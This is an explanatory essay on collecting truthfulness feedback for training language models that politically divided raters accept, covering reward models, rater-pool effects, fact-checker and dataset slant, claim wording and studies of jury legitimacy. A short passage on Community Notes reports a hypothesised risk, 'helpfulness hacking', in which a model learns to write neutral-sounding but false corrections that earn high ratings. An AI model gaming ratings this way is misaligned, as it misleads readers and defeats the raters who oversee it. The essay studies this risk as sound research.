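# Building truthfulness feedback that politically divided raters will accept as legitimate

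## What truthfulness feedback is and why political division makes it hard

Truthfulness feedback consists of human judgments about what is true, which developers use to train and test AI language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. In its simplest form, a person called a rater reads a statement and gives it a truthfulness label of true, false, partly true or unsettled. Developers need these labels because a language model first learns to predict text, and that text contains many falsehoods.

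On most subjects, labels cost money and raters make mistakes. Political division adds another problem. When people disagree along political lines about whether a factual claim is true, which makes it a contested claim, the two sides label it differently, and each tends to see the other's raters as partisans. They then distrust any model that learns from those raters. So a developer needs correct labels, produced by a process that people on both sides accept.

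### From a judgment to a model's behavior

The standard method for training a model on people's judgments is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *RLNVR* (2025), a paper on training models from users' engagement, divides RLHF into three stages. Developers first fine-tune the model on example answers that people wrote. They then train a second model, the reward model, on people's comparisons of answers. Finally, they train the main model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

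Judgments about truth enter mostly at the second stage. A rater sees a question, say whether violent crime rose in a certain year, along with two answers, and picks the better one. The reward model takes in a question and an answer and returns a number. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) gives the usual formula connecting those numbers to the raters' choices:

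P(rater prefers answer 1) = σ(r₁ − r₂)

Here r₁ and r₂ are the scores of the two answers, and σ is the logistic function, which converts any number into a probability. If the scores are equal, the formula predicts that raters will choose each answer half the time. If the first answer leads by 2, it predicts that they will choose that answer about 88% of the time. Developers adjust the reward model until its predictions fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. They can also use truthfulness labels on single statements, by training the reward model to score statements labeled true above those labeled false. They can hold back some of these labels to test the finished model.

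In the third stage, the main model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. People read very few of these answers. The textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* explains that the reward model stands in for human raters because their time is expensive. Some newer methods skip the reward model and adjust the main model directly from the comparisons, but they depend on the same human judgments.

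RLHF seems to help with truthfulness in general. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) credits it with making language models significantly more truthful, helpful and controllable. But a reward model learns what raters approve of. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that a high reward means most people think the answer is good. The difference between approval and truth hardly matters when most raters know the truth or can look it up, but when most of them share a mistake, training pushes the model toward it.

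### Why politics is harder than arithmetic or code

Developers don't need raters for some tasks. In *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book about failed training runs, Verma (2026) distinguishes training against a learned judge from training against a program. The program might be a unit test, which runs a piece of code to check that it behaves correctly, or a check that the model's final answer exactly matches a stored one. If the question is 17 times 24, the program checks that the answer is 408. The result doesn't depend on the programmer's politics, and anyone who doubts it can run the check again.

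Training can go wrong even when the correct answers are known. Verma describes a reward that rose for 1,302 training steps while accuracy fell, though he could detect the problem because he had correct answers to compare against.

No such program exists for the claim that immigration lowers wages. Somebody has to decide which workers to count, over what period, and how much weight to give to studies that disagree, and each of these decisions can favor one side. A developer could of course write down an answer key and have a program check the model against it. That would only move the quarrel to the key. (Some political claims are easy to check, such as how a senator voted on a bill. The hard cases are those where people disagree about what the evidence shows or whose evidence to believe.)

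Political disagreement among raters differs from random error, although the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) groups rater disagreement with data quality. Random errors tend to cancel when a developer hires more raters, but political disagreement does not. As a simplified case, suppose that every rater from one party prefers answer A, every rater from the other party prefers answer B, and 60% of the raters come from the first party. The formula above then fits the data best when A leads B by the natural logarithm of 0.6/0.4, or about 0.41. Hiring ten times as many raters in the same proportions does not change that lead. Reversing the proportions gives B the lead, even though the facts are the same.

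Training can then turn a modest majority among raters into a model that almost always gives the majority's answer. Developers commonly add a penalty that keeps the main model from moving too far from its starting point. With the standard form of that penalty, ideal training multiplies the model's starting odds of giving A rather than B by e^(lead/β), where β is the weight of the penalty. If β is 0.1, a lead of 0.41 multiplies the odds by about 58, so a model that began by giving each answer half the time would then give A about 98% of the time. Real training only approximates this ideal, and β varies, but the example shows how much a model's answers can depend on who is in the pool of raters.

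Truthfulness labels apply only to disputes about facts, such as whether a minimum wage increase reduced employment in a particular city. Whether higher pay would justify some lost jobs is a dispute about values, which employment figures can't settle. But many political statements, such as "the policy failed," mix fact and value.

### Accuracy and legitimacy

The accuracy of a labeling process is the degree to which its labels match the facts. Researchers can estimate it by mixing in claims whose answers are well established and counting how many the process gets right. Legitimacy is people's acceptance that a process has the right to decide, even when they dislike its decision. Voters treat an election count as legitimate when they accept it even though their candidate lost, but their acceptance does not prove that the officials counted correctly.

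A feedback process can be accurate without being seen as legitimate, and vice versa. For example, a professional fact-checker might correctly rate a popular claim as false. But Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, write that professional fact-checking "lacks trust by large segments of the public." The rating won't settle the question for people who distrust fact-checkers, and some will take it as further evidence that fact-checkers are against them. A model trained on such ratings could be right about the claim while many people still regard it as belonging to the other side.

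The same paper contains an example of the opposite failure. The paper is about Community Notes, the system on the social network X in which users write and rate short corrections to posts. X displays a note only when raters who usually disagree with one another find it helpful. Li and colleagues propose letting language models write notes too, while leaving the rating to people. They warn that a model trained to earn high ratings might become very good at writing notes that sound neutral and appear well sourced but are wrong. Raters on both sides could approve such a note in good faith. Li and colleagues call this "helpfulness hacking" and present it as a risk, not as something they have observed. If it happened, varied raters would have agreed across the divide, so the process would look legitimate by any ordinary standard even though the correction was false.

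Li and colleagues also argue that people trust Community Notes because of who evaluates the notes, not who writes them. This is plausible, and if true it is important for developers, because the choice of raters would matter more than the origin of the text. But they don't test the idea in the paper, and three of them work on Community Notes at X.

It also matters whose acceptance counts, because raters and the public may judge the same procedure differently. Raters have read the instructions, looked at the evidence and had their say. A conservative rater whose view on one claim loses out may still consider the procedure fair because she saw how it worked. Members of the public will mostly hear about the labels secondhand, if at all, and possibly from a politician who wants them to be angry. Ordinary RLHF, as Li and colleagues point out, often relies on a small group of labelers, so a developer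 could satisfy every one of them and learn very little about how the country would react. Conversely, the public might trust a panel because a press release described it as balanced, while its own members thought the procedure was rushed. In Community Notes the two groups are closer, since the raters are users of the platform and outsiders can inspect the notes and ratings. But these raters chose to take part, and their approval of a note does not mean that everyone who reads it approves.

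### Why developers face the problem now

Chatbots have become a common source of political information in the United States. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026) cites a Pew Research Center survey from earlier that year in which about half of American adults said they use chatbots, and about 42% of those users said they search for information with them. Critics on more than one side have since accused chatbots of political bias.

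On December 1, 2026, Vice President JD Vance, a Republican, told an audience at Samford University in Alabama that the creators of nearly every powerful model are "extremely progressive in their politics" and will embed their worldview in every answer. He named Elon Musk, whose company makes Grok, as a possible exception, according to Webindia123's *US VP Vance accuses AI developers of pushing "extremely" progressive, secular views* (2026). Four days later, Molloy's *The Right's "Liberal Bias" Con Is Alive and Well* (2026), published in the left-leaning magazine The New Republic, replied that Musk is "the one guy who's been caught doing it." A coalition of advocacy groups made a related complaint to the US government in Public Citizen's *Third Letter Sent to OMB Urging the Suspension and Removal of Grok*. The coalition objected mainly to sexual imagery generated by Grok, but also charged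 that Grok's false and conspiratorial content breaks federal rules on neutral AI.

Both camps can cite tests of the models as evidence of bias. In June, *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, 2026) reported on a Washington Post test that put policy questions to several models. The model behind ChatGPT answered nearly every question with left-leaning arguments alone, Gemini offered both sides more than 90% of the time, and even Grok cited left-leaning arguments more often on average. In October, the research studio Convovo ordered models to name one candidate in each of nearly 500 midterm races. Grok chose the Republican in 92% of its answers and OpenAI's GPT model chose the Democrat in 97%, according to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026). OpenAI objected that the researchers had used a developer interface, which does not reflect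 what people see in ChatGPT.

Listing arguments about a policy and picking a candidate on command are quite different tasks, so the two tests' results for Grok don't necessarily conflict, though they appear to. More importantly, neither test measured whether the models' factual statements were true. Choosing a candidate is largely a matter of values, so a developer with perfect truthfulness labels could still fail both tests. Labels can support a narrower defense, that a model's answers on contested facts merely follow the evidence. A developer who makes that defense will have to explain who judged the evidence and why the other side should trust them.

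In a May 13, 2026 letter, Representatives Michael Lawler, a Republican, and Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, warned seven AI companies that even a small bias "in either direction" could shape how voters see candidates (Office of Rep. Lawler, 2026). They asked how the companies assess the partisan balance of their training sources, and whether human reviewers or automated systems catch biased or inaccurate answers about candidates.

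### The steps of the task

Building feedback that could stand up to such questions involves a series of decisions, and a mistake in an early one is hard to repair later. Most of the available evidence comes from the United States and from Community Notes, so it may not carry over to countries with several large parties, or to paid raters working for an AI company. The steps run roughly as follows:

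1. Choose which claims to label, and word them so that raters on both sides are judging the same thing.
2. Choose judges whom both sides will trust.
3. Get careful ratings from them, and measure how accurate those ratings are.
4. Combine the ratings so that agreement across the political divide counts for more than the size of either camp.
5. Work out what requiring such agreement costs, both in accuracy and in coverage, the share of claims that receive any label at all.
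6. Protect the ratings from organized groups that try to manipulate them, and the process from anyone who tries to take it over.
7. Turn the labels into a training signal.
8. Test the trained model with people from both sides.

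## Choosing which claims to label and how to word them

A set of labels can be politically slanted even if every label is correct. Suppose politicians on the left and on the right each make 1,000 factual claims in a year, and 200 on each side are false. A checker labels 100 of the right's false claims but only 20 of the left's, along with 50 true claims from each side. All 220 labels are correct, but two-thirds of the right's labeled claims are false, compared with under a third of the left's. The real figure is one-fifth for both. A reward model trained on this set can learn to treat claims that sound right-wing as probably false, including claims nobody has checked. Hiring better raters won't help, because they never see the claims the checker passed over.

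### What fact-checkers choose to check

The archives of professional fact-checkers provide ready-made labels, but the claims in them aren't a random sample. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (2026) describes how Full Fact, a British fact-checking organization, and others like it work. Software helps their staff find checkable claims in the news, politics and social media. The staff decide which to check based partly on whether a claim could harm people's lives and whether Facebook or Instagram users have flagged it. They don't publish every investigation, and what they publish leans toward false claims and clear-cut cases. Training a model on their archives will therefore give it too few examples of true or unsettled claims.

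Chuai, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Is Fact-Checking Politically Neutral?*, looked for partisan patterns in 35,014 statements that PolitiFact and Snopes checked between 2008 and 2023. They searched the statements for the names of 3,703 Republican and Democratic politicians and found at least one in 9,308. Of these, 4,455 mentioned mainly Democrats and 4,403 mainly Republicans. They then used logistic regression to test whether such mentions were more common in false statements than in true ones, controlling for the year, the individual fact-checker, the statement's length and the time until the next election.

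The odds that a statement mentioned mainly Democrats were 88% higher among false statements than among true ones. For Republicans, the odds were 26.5% lower. If 10% of true statements mentioned mainly Democrats, odds 88% higher would mean that about 17% of false ones did. Chuai and colleagues counted PolitiFact's "half true" and Snopes's "mixture" as false, but leaving those statements out did not qualitatively change the results.

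A statement that names a Democrat may come from someone else, and if it is false, it is often an attack. When Chuai and colleagues combined the names with a count of words expressing contempt, anger or disgust, false statements scored as pro-Republican on average and true ones as pro-Democratic. Fact-checkers may look for falsehoods that hurt Democrats, or more such falsehoods may circulate, as some other research suggests. The researchers say they can't separate the two explanations without a representative sample of all the misinformation in circulation.

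Wack, Duskin and Hodel (2024), in *Political Fact-Checking Efforts are Constrained by Deficiencies in Coverage, Speed, and Reach*, came closer to such a sample by starting from rumors instead of fact-checks. They took 135 false, misleading or unsubstantiated rumors that academic groups had recorded on Twitter around the 2022 US midterm elections, and searched Google for a fact-check of each. Fact-checkers had covered 63 of the rumors (47%), including 52% of the 113 right-leaning ones but only 21% of the 19 left-leaning ones.

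Much of that gap seems to come from the type of claim. Fact-checkers covered all 9 rumors about statistically improbable results but only 6 of 32 about voter suppression. After accounting for such differences, Wack and colleagues found little evidence that partisanship mattered. They suggest that fact-checkers prefer claims they can easily disprove. A vote total is easier to check than one person's story of being turned away at the polls. I treat this evidence as suggestive.

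 With only 19 left-leaning rumors the comparison is fragile, and the people who compiled the list made choices of their own.

Even if the explanation clears the fact-checkers of favoritism, the developer still has a problem. The verdicts used to train the model are lopsided whatever the cause, and a conservative who counts them will find 59 rumors from his own side and 4 from the other. The complaint also extends beyond the United States. *Independent fact-checking organizations exhibit a departure from political neutrality* (2024) reached the conclusion in its title by studying fact-checkers in the United States and India.

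### Slant in ready-made datasets

Many researchers train and test models on datasets that others compiled, often partly from these archives. Thibault, Curtis and colleagues (2025) gathered 75 such datasets in *A Guide to Misinformation Detection Data and Evaluation* and audited the 45 that contain only short claims or only longer passages. In one test for shortcuts, they trained a simple classifier that used only a dataset's 40 most frequent words. Without access to evidence, it should have done little better than guessing, but it did far better on six of the claim datasets and six of the nine passage datasets.

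The worst political example is TruthSeeker2023, a collection of tweets. Of the tweets that mention Biden, 10,620 are labeled false and 44 true. All 2,584 that mention Harris are labeled false, while 63% of those that mention Trump are labeled true. A model can score well on this dataset by relying on the names, but it would then label accurate claims about Biden false, whether they praise or criticize him.

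The team also used GPT-4 Turbo to classify which party each claim favored. Across the datasets, 19.4% of false claims leaned Republican and 9.4% Democratic. Among true claims, 9.5% leaned Republican and 12.1% Democratic. The model received only the text of each claim, so it could miss sarcasm or context, and its classifications may be politically biased.

Some datasets don't label individual claims. *Yesterday's News* (2024), a survey of how compilers get their labels, describes datasets in which people verified only the true articles or only the false ones and chose the rest by the publisher's reputation. In others, compilers checked one claim in an article and applied the verdict to the whole article. The ISOT Fake News dataset takes its true articles from Reuters and its fake ones from websites that PolitiFact considers unreliable, so a model can do well by recognizing Reuters's house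 style. Readers of a low-rated site could fairly object that even an unreliable site publishes some true stories.

### Rules for selecting claims

A developer who collects new labels can set a rule in advance for selecting claims. The usual rule is to let editors choose. This helps make the labels accurate, because editors tend to pick claims they can settle, but it leaves out much of what people argue about. It also invites suspicion, because every choice is discretionary.

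Random sampling from the questions that users put to a chatbot removes that discretion. It also shows how the model performs in actual use, which a hand-picked set can't do. Accuracy will probably look worse, because the sample includes the vague and difficult claims that editors avoid. The sample also has to be large. If one question in 50 contains a contested claim, a developer needs 50,000 questions to find 1,000 such claims. The developer can reduce that number by sampling political questions at ten times the rate of other questions and giving each a tenth of the weight in the results. A random sample can still be politically unbalanced, because if one side's supporters use the chatbot more, their concerns will dominate.

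Under a nomination rule, each side submits the same number of claims. Both sides can then see their concerns in the set, which should make the process seem fairer. However, partisans will tend to nominate their opponents' most embarrassing falsehoods, so the set can't show how common falsehoods are on either side. The verdicts may also favor one side even though the nominations were equal. The developer should say so before the labels come in, or there will be pressure to make the verdicts balance.

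Weighting claims by reach puts effort into the ones that most people encounter, but covers the rest poorly. Fact-checkers seem to do little of this. Wack and colleagues found that they covered 54% of the most viral rumors, compared with 47% of all rumors. A claim's popularity on X may also be a poor guide to what people ask a chatbot. If one side's false claims spread further, that side will receive more "false" labels and may feel singled out.

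These judgments about fairness rest on reasoning, not on experiments comparing the rules. A reasonable compromise is to test the model on a random sample, add nominated claims that the sample missed, and report the results for each group separately. For training, the developer can also use the same proportions of true and false claims from each side, so that partisan wording no longer predicts the label. This removes the shortcut in the opening example, but the balanced set can't be used to measure which side is more often wrong.

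### Splitting a sentence into parts

Raters can rarely judge a political sentence as written. For example, the invented sentence "Illegal immigrants have brought a crime wave to this city, and the mayor should be ashamed" contains at least six parts.

| Part | Kind | Can it receive a truthfulness label? |
|---|---|---|
| More immigrants without legal status lived in the city in 2025 than in 2020 | Fact | Yes, if a good estimate exists |
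| Police recorded more violent crimes per 100,000 residents in 2025 than in 2020 | Fact | Yes |
| Courts convicted these immigrants of violent crimes at a higher rate than other residents | Fact | Yes, but "unsettled" if the records omit legal status |
| The immigrants' arrival caused the increase in crime | Cause | Yes, but often "unsettled" |
| An increase of this size is a "crime wave" | Definition | Only after someone sets a threshold |
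| The mayor should be ashamed | Value | No |

Splitting increases coverage, because raters who would never agree on the whole sentence may agree on the police figures. It also shows what they disagree about. The immigrant population and the crime rate could both have risen without one causing the other, so labeling those two parts true does not show that the speaker is right. The developer should keep the parts linked to the original sentence and record that the accusation depends on the causal part.

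Definitions need particular care because they can affect whether a claim is true. Counting arrests may give a different result from counting convictions, and "immigrants" may or may not include people with legal status. Where the sides prefer different definitions, the developer can write a claim using each definition and label both. Ideally, people from both sides approve the wording before anyone looks up the figures.

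A claim also needs enough context. Thibault and colleagues give the example "The senator said the earth is flat," which nobody can check without knowing which senator. They had eight experts examine 1,230 claims from 29 datasets and concluded that at least half were impossible to assess without searching for more information. Even with web search, most of the datasets failed to meet the fairly lenient standard of having 75% of their claims be checkable. Recording the speaker, date and place with each claim would prevent some of these failures.

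Vague claims are easy to misread, even when raters know who is speaking. Van der Velden, Loecherbach and colleagues (2025), in *Whose truth is it anyway?*, tested this with about 2,000 people in the Netherlands and 2,000 in the United States. Some participants read a specific sentence, such as Republicans saying that immigration should be made more difficult, and others read a vague one, such as Republicans saying that many immigrants are crossing the border. Participants then said whether the party was for, against or taking no position, judging only from the sentence. They almost always read the specific sentences correctly, but they usually saw a position in vague sentences that stated none. Their ideological distance from the party made little difference overall.

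The researchers also replaced the party's name with "X" for some participants. This did not reduce the effect of ideology, which was small to begin with. But in an exploratory analysis, 80% of participants read too much into vague sentences when the name was hidden, compared with 85% when they saw it. The experiment gives only indirect guidance, because it measured how people read a party's position, not whether they judged claims accurately, but it suggests that making a claim specific helps more than hiding its source. Hiding the speaker's name makes sense when it adds nothing, but not when the claim is about what that person did.

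### Choosing a label scale

A true/false scale is easy to use, but someone has to decide where to put the claims in between. Chuai and colleagues counted PolitiFact's "half true" as false. Soprano, Tapu and colleagues (2025), in *The Magnitude of Truth*, grouped it with the true ratings when they reduced PolitiFact's scale to two levels. Both choices are defensible, but they give the same verdict opposite labels. If one party's politicians receive more "half true" ratings than the other's, the choice can also change which party looks more truthful.

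More levels avoid that cut but ask raters to make finer distinctions. Soprano and colleagues compared PolitiFact's six-level scale, which runs from "pants on fire" to "true," with an open-ended scale on which raters could enter any positive number. For 120 PolitiFact claims, 20 from each level, they collected ten open-ended ratings per claim and compared them with ten six-level ratings per claim that La Barbera and colleagues had gathered earlier with the same experimental design. Because one rater's 50 might be another's 5, they rescaled each person's numbers to run from 0 to 5:

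rescaled rating = 5 × (rating − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

A rater who entered 2, 10 and 50 would get rescaled scores of 0, about 0.8 and 5. The formula makes raters' scores comparable, but it discards information. If someone saw only false claims, the least false would still get a 5.

After the researchers pooled the ratings, the scales performed about equally well. Reduced to two levels, the pooled ratings matched PolitiFact 83% of the time with the six-level scale and 80% with the open-ended one. They matched the exact level only 37% and 32% of the time. On average, raters barely distinguished "pants on fire," "false" and "mostly false" claims. Soprano and colleagues therefore suggest merging those three levels, merging "mostly true" with "true," and keeping "half true" separate. A short scale also gives the two sides fewer boundaries to dispute when a claim is contested.

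A scale from false to true has no natural place for an unsettled claim. Raters might give the same middle score to a half-true claim, where the evidence supports one part and contradicts another, and to an unsettled claim, where the evidence doesn't decide the matter. But a chatbot should correct the wrong part of the half-true claim and explain the uncertainty about the unsettled one. Thibault and colleagues used the labels true, false, mixed and unknown when they merged their datasets, but their "unknown" also covers claims whose labels carried no information about truth. A developer should record separately whether the evidence is inconclusive, the wording is unclear or the raters disagree.

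Claims that are true but misleading also need separate treatment. Suppose a politician says that murders doubled in a town last year, and they rose from one to two. The developer can label the statement true but misleading, and write out the conclusion it invites, perhaps that the town has become much more dangerous, as a separate claim for raters to judge. Labeling the statement false would teach the model to deny a correct figure and give the politician's supporters good reason to complain, while labeling it only as true would teach the model to repeat the figure without the context.

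Without such distinctions, a dataset can penalize good answers. Thibault and colleagues had two experts review 100 answers in which GPT-4, after searching the web, disagreed with the official label on a claim from LIAR-New, a set of PolitiFact claims. The experts agreed that the reasoning was valid in 55 of them. PolitiFact had rated one statement false because it came from a fake video, but the dataset's version didn't mention the video, and the statement by itself was true.

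*Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) reports a similar problem in datasets for testing automated fact-checkers. The researchers used language models to find doubtful labels, then examined those cases by hand. They classed 159 examples as ambiguous, compared with 68 in which the model was wrong. They agreed with each other only 52.4% of the time, though these cases had been selected for being doubtful. They corrected the wrong labels and moved the ambiguous examples into a separate dataset. *Can LLMs Automate Fact-Checking Article Writing?* (2025) describes a comparable collection of 240 claims from Snopes that were neither completely true nor completely false. The researchers assembled it because fact-checkers told them that a useful system must handle such claims.

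## Whom each side trusts to judge

Once a developer has a list of clearly worded claims, someone has to judge them. Professional fact-checkers are the obvious candidates, but many Republicans have long suspected them of favoring the other side. The alternatives include subject experts, panels of ordinary people, software, and the mixed crowd of users behind Community Notes.

### Distrust of professional fact-checkers

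In a Pew Research Center survey conducted in February and March 2019, 70% of Republicans said fact-checkers tend to favor one side, compared with 29% of Democrats (Walker and Gottfried, 2019, *Republicans far more likely than Democrats to say fact-checkers...*). Independents were almost evenly split. Members of both parties were more likely to say this about news organizations, at 89% of Republicans and 57% of Democrats.

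The 2019 figures are more than seven years old and may be out of date, because partisan trust can change quickly. In 2024, 26% of Republicans and 72% of Democrats had at least moderate trust in what federal agencies told them about the government. By the summer of 2026, with Donald Trump back in the presidency, the figures were 49% for Republicans and 41% for Democrats, according to AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026). *Americans' Trust in Information From News Organizations Has Risen* (Eddy, 2026) also reported an increase across parties over the past year. Neither result is about fact-checkers.

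The most relevant recent surveys date from January 2025, just after Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, announced that it would stop working with fact-checkers in the United States. One, reported in Boston University's *Across parties, Americans accept removal of false health info* (2025), asked 1,003 adults about posts that spread unverified public health information. In that survey, 73% of Democrats, 62% of independents and 55% of Republicans found it acceptable for platforms to rely on independent fact-checking organizations to verify such posts.

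The researchers David Rand and Cameron Martel surveyed nearly 1,000 people that same month and described the results in *We need content moderation*, an opinion piece in The Hill. They found that 63% of Republicans supported putting "false information" labels on posts that independent fact-checkers had judged false. Asked who should evaluate posts, only 8% of respondents, and 11% of Republicans, chose users alone. About 39% of respondents chose fact-checkers alone, and another 40% chose fact-checkers and users together.

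The questions differ, so the answers don't show that Republicans have changed their minds since 2019. Someone can think that fact-checkers lean left and still prefer them to nobody, or to strangers on Facebook. Rand and Martel also described the fact-checkers in their question as independent and said the labels would link to correct information, which probably made them more appealing. Issues & Insights (2025), a conservative opinion site, reported that a plurality of Americans in its own January poll saw Meta's decision as a victory for free speech, which is also consistent with the other answers.

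Low support in the Boston University survey also does not necessarily mean opposition. Only 48% of respondents accepted community notes as a way to verify health posts, compared with 63% for fact-checkers, but similar shares objected to each (19% and 16%). Most of the difference in support comes from people who neither agreed nor disagreed, who made up a third of respondents on community notes.

### The charge of bias and the reply

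PolitiFact reported that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, justified the company's decision by saying that fact-checkers had been "too politically biased" and had destroyed more trust than they created. Conservative critics have tried to document such bias by counting ratings. NewsBusters' *PolitiFact Angrily Obsesses Over Trump on 'Fact Checks,' Goes Soft on Biden* (2020) cites 297 PolitiFact ratings of Trump from 2017 and 2018, of which 209 were "mostly false" or worse.

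Such a count can't show whether PolitiFact singled Trump out, or checked him often because he was president and rated him harshly because he said many false things. Greene, Pisharody and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-checks focus on famous politicians, not partisans*, tried to separate partisanship from prominence by studying how often fact-checkers examined each member of Congress from 2018 to 2021. They found that Republicans did not receive more checks than Democrats. This is good evidence against the complaint that fact-checkers examine Republicans more often, but the study doesn't cover Trump, who was never in Congress, and counting checks can't show whether the verdicts were fair.

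The fact-checkers' reply was mostly about censorship. Neil Brown, president of the nonprofit that owns PolitiFact, said Meta set its own tools and rules, while the fact-checkers offered independent review and showed their sources. PolitiFact's editor-in-chief said she did not recognize the "censorious" program Meta described (Sanders (2025), in *Meta breaks up with fact-checkers. Here’s how it affects PolitiFact*). Meta did decide what happened to a post after a fact-checker rated it, but that will not reassure a Republican who thinks the ratings themselves are slanted.

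An AI developer who buys labels from fact-checkers is in Meta's position. The developer decides how strongly a "false" label affects the model, but people who dislike the result may blame the fact-checkers. Stray and Sneider (2025), in *Meta Dropped Fact-Checking Because of Politics*, agree that Meta's motives were political but argue that its fact-checking program never achieved trust or scale. A developer who adopted the same arrangement would probably have the same problems with trust and scale.

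The pattern also appears outside the United States. Reuters Institute's *How the public checks information it thinks might be wrong* reports that, in a survey across many countries, people on the political right were less likely to say they would use a fact-checking site to verify something. The survey also found that a fifth of respondents could not place themselves on the left-right scale, more than the 15% who identified with either the left or the right. Those who could not place themselves were much less likely to turn to any of the leading sources, and 29% did not know what they would do to check a claim. A panel with equal numbers from each party might satisfy both parties but still mean little to this group.

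### Experts against ordinary people

*Perceived legitimacy of layperson and expert content moderators* (Martel, Berinsky and colleagues, 2025) reports the most useful experiment on whom people would prefer as judges, which asking them whether fact-checkers are biased doesn't reveal. In July and August 2023, 3,000 Americans, matched to the national population, rated different "juries" that would decide whether to label online content "harmfully misleading" on a platform such as Facebook.

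The researchers compared nine kinds of decision-maker:

- Three were panels of experts: professional fact-checkers, professional journalists, or specialists in the subject, such as health professionals for medical claims.
- Three were panels of ordinary people: a nationally representative group, a politically balanced group, or randomly chosen users of the platform.
- The other three were a computer algorithm, the head of the social media company and a coin flip, which the researchers expected to do badly.

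Lay juries had 3, 30 or 3,000 members, who either had no qualifications or had passed a test of news knowledge and reasoning. Expert juries always had three members with professional qualifications. In both types, members either discussed the content or judged it independently. Each participant saw 20 juries in pairs, rated each jury and chose between the two in each pair.

Before rating a jury, participants had to imagine that it had made a decision they disagreed with. This is a demanding and appropriate test of legitimacy. They then said how much they agreed with five statements, including that the jury could be trusted and that it should be the authority making these decisions. The researchers averaged the answers into a score from 1 to 7, where 4 is neutral.

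| Who decides | Average legitimacy score |
|---|---|
| 3 subject experts | 4.17 |
| 3 professional fact-checkers | 4.14 |
| 3 professional journalists | 3.72 |
| 3 laypeople, politically balanced | 3.61 |
| 3 laypeople, nationally representative | 3.45 |
| 3 users of the platform | 3.15 |
| Computer algorithm | 2.97 |
| Head of the company | 2.79 |
| Coin flip | 2.78 |
| 30 laypeople, nationally representative, who passed the test and discuss | 4.21 |
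| 30 laypeople, politically balanced, who passed the test and discuss | 4.15 |

*All the three-person panels in this table judge without discussion, and their lay members have no qualifications. Scores other than those for subject experts and the two 30-person juries come from subtracting Martel and colleagues' estimated differences from the experts' score.*

A small, unqualified lay jury therefore had much less legitimacy than subject experts or fact-checkers, even when it was politically balanced. But increasing the jury from 3 to 30 members and adding the knowledge test each raised its legitimacy, and the gains largely added up. With 30 members, the test and discussion, the representative and balanced juries matched the legitimacy of subject experts who worked without discussion.

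Going from 30 members to 3,000 did not further increase public acceptance. Developers therefore don't need to collect 3,000 judgments per claim, which would be extremely expensive, but they also can't gain more acceptance just by hiring a bigger crowd. A bigger crowd may still help with accuracy.

Discussion helped most juries, adding about 0.16 points for subject experts and roughly half as much for journalists. For small, untested, politically balanced juries, the estimates imply that it added almost nothing. People may expect three partisans to argue unproductively, but the experiment can't show whether that is the reason. The evidence is mixed on whether discussion also makes judgments more accurate.

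### Where the parties differ

Republicans gave experts lower scores than Democrats did, and the difference was larger for fact-checkers than for subject experts. But among the baseline panels, Republicans still rated subject experts and fact-checkers the two most legitimate, above lay juries, as did respondents overall. This is evidence against the idea that conservatives would prefer ordinary users to judge.

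The order changed when Martel and colleagues compared the best version of each panel. Republicans rated the best lay juries (large, tested and allowed to discuss) above expert juries that discuss, while Democrats still preferred the experts. Independents rated the two about equally, at 4.01 for the lay juries and 3.98 for the experts. Republicans and Democrats gave similar scores to basic lay juries, so most of the partisan disagreement was about experts.

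Republicans rate experts lower, but the researchers point out that the knowledge test made lay juries more legitimate to Republicans too. This suggests that Republicans value competence but suspect the people who usually have the credentials. That seems right in general, though there was no evidence that the test raised Republicans' ratings of politically balanced juries. They may have felt that balance already dealt with their main concern, or the sample may have been too small to detect a modest effect.

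The comparison between the best panels is also uneven, because expert panels always had three members while lay juries could have 30. Since size made lay juries more legitimate, some of the Republican preference for the best lay jury may be a preference for more judges. A panel of 30 experts might have done better. Political balance was a feature only of lay juries, so the experiment did not test a panel of experts from both parties, which many developers would think of first.

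Even the best scores were close to neutral. Among Republicans, only subject experts who confer and the best lay juries came near the middle of the scale. The researchers attribute the low scores largely to asking people to imagine a decision they disliked. Still, a developer should expect the losing side to tolerate a good process at most.

Several features of the study limit what a developer can take from it. Participants never saw a real decision, and a rating of an imaginary jury may not survive a ruling on something they care about. "Harmfully misleading" combines a judgment about truth with one about harm, whereas a truthfulness label should cover only the first. And participants were thinking about posts on Facebook. They might want different judges for the answers of a chatbot, which speaks to each user in private and doesn't take down anybody's post. (All of them were American, as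 well.)

With those reservations, the results point toward using subject experts together with a fairly large, tested lay panel. Experts alone suit Democrats better, while a strong lay panel suits Republicans better, and 40% of respondents in Rand and Martel's later survey chose a combination of fact-checkers and users. Experts could assemble the evidence and the lay panel could give the label. Alternatively, both could label every claim separately, and the developer could publish the cases where they differ. None of these studies compared the two arrangements, so a developer would need to test them.

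### Why impartial software did not win

Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes*, tested whether an algorithm, which belongs to no party, could avoid this problem. Their participants were 93 American Facebook users, fairly evenly divided among liberals, conservatives and independents.

The researchers narrowed 58 real posts to nine that people strongly disagreed about, covering incitement to violence, hate speech and misinformation. Each participant saw four posts, each with a decision to take it down or leave it up. They told participants that the decision came from a paid contractor, an algorithm, an expert panel or a jury of users. The researchers had actually assigned the decisions at random, so differences in the ratings could not come from one process making better decisions.

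When participants compared the four processes at the end, 51% called the algorithm the most impartial and 28% chose the expert panel. But the expert panel scored higher on legitimacy, which the researchers measured with five questions whose combined score could vary by 20 points. It scored 1.8 points higher than the algorithm and 1.7 points higher than the jury. People who distrusted the algorithm believed it had no agenda, but they often said that it lacked human understanding or performed poorly.

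More recent polling suggests that this doubt remains, even though AI has improved a lot since then. AP-NORC found in summer 2026 that only 9% of Americans were very or extremely likely to consider information factual because an AI bot or agent had verified it, while 66% were not too likely or not at all likely to. The share who were very or extremely likely to was 49% when scientists had verified the information and 11% when most people think it is true.

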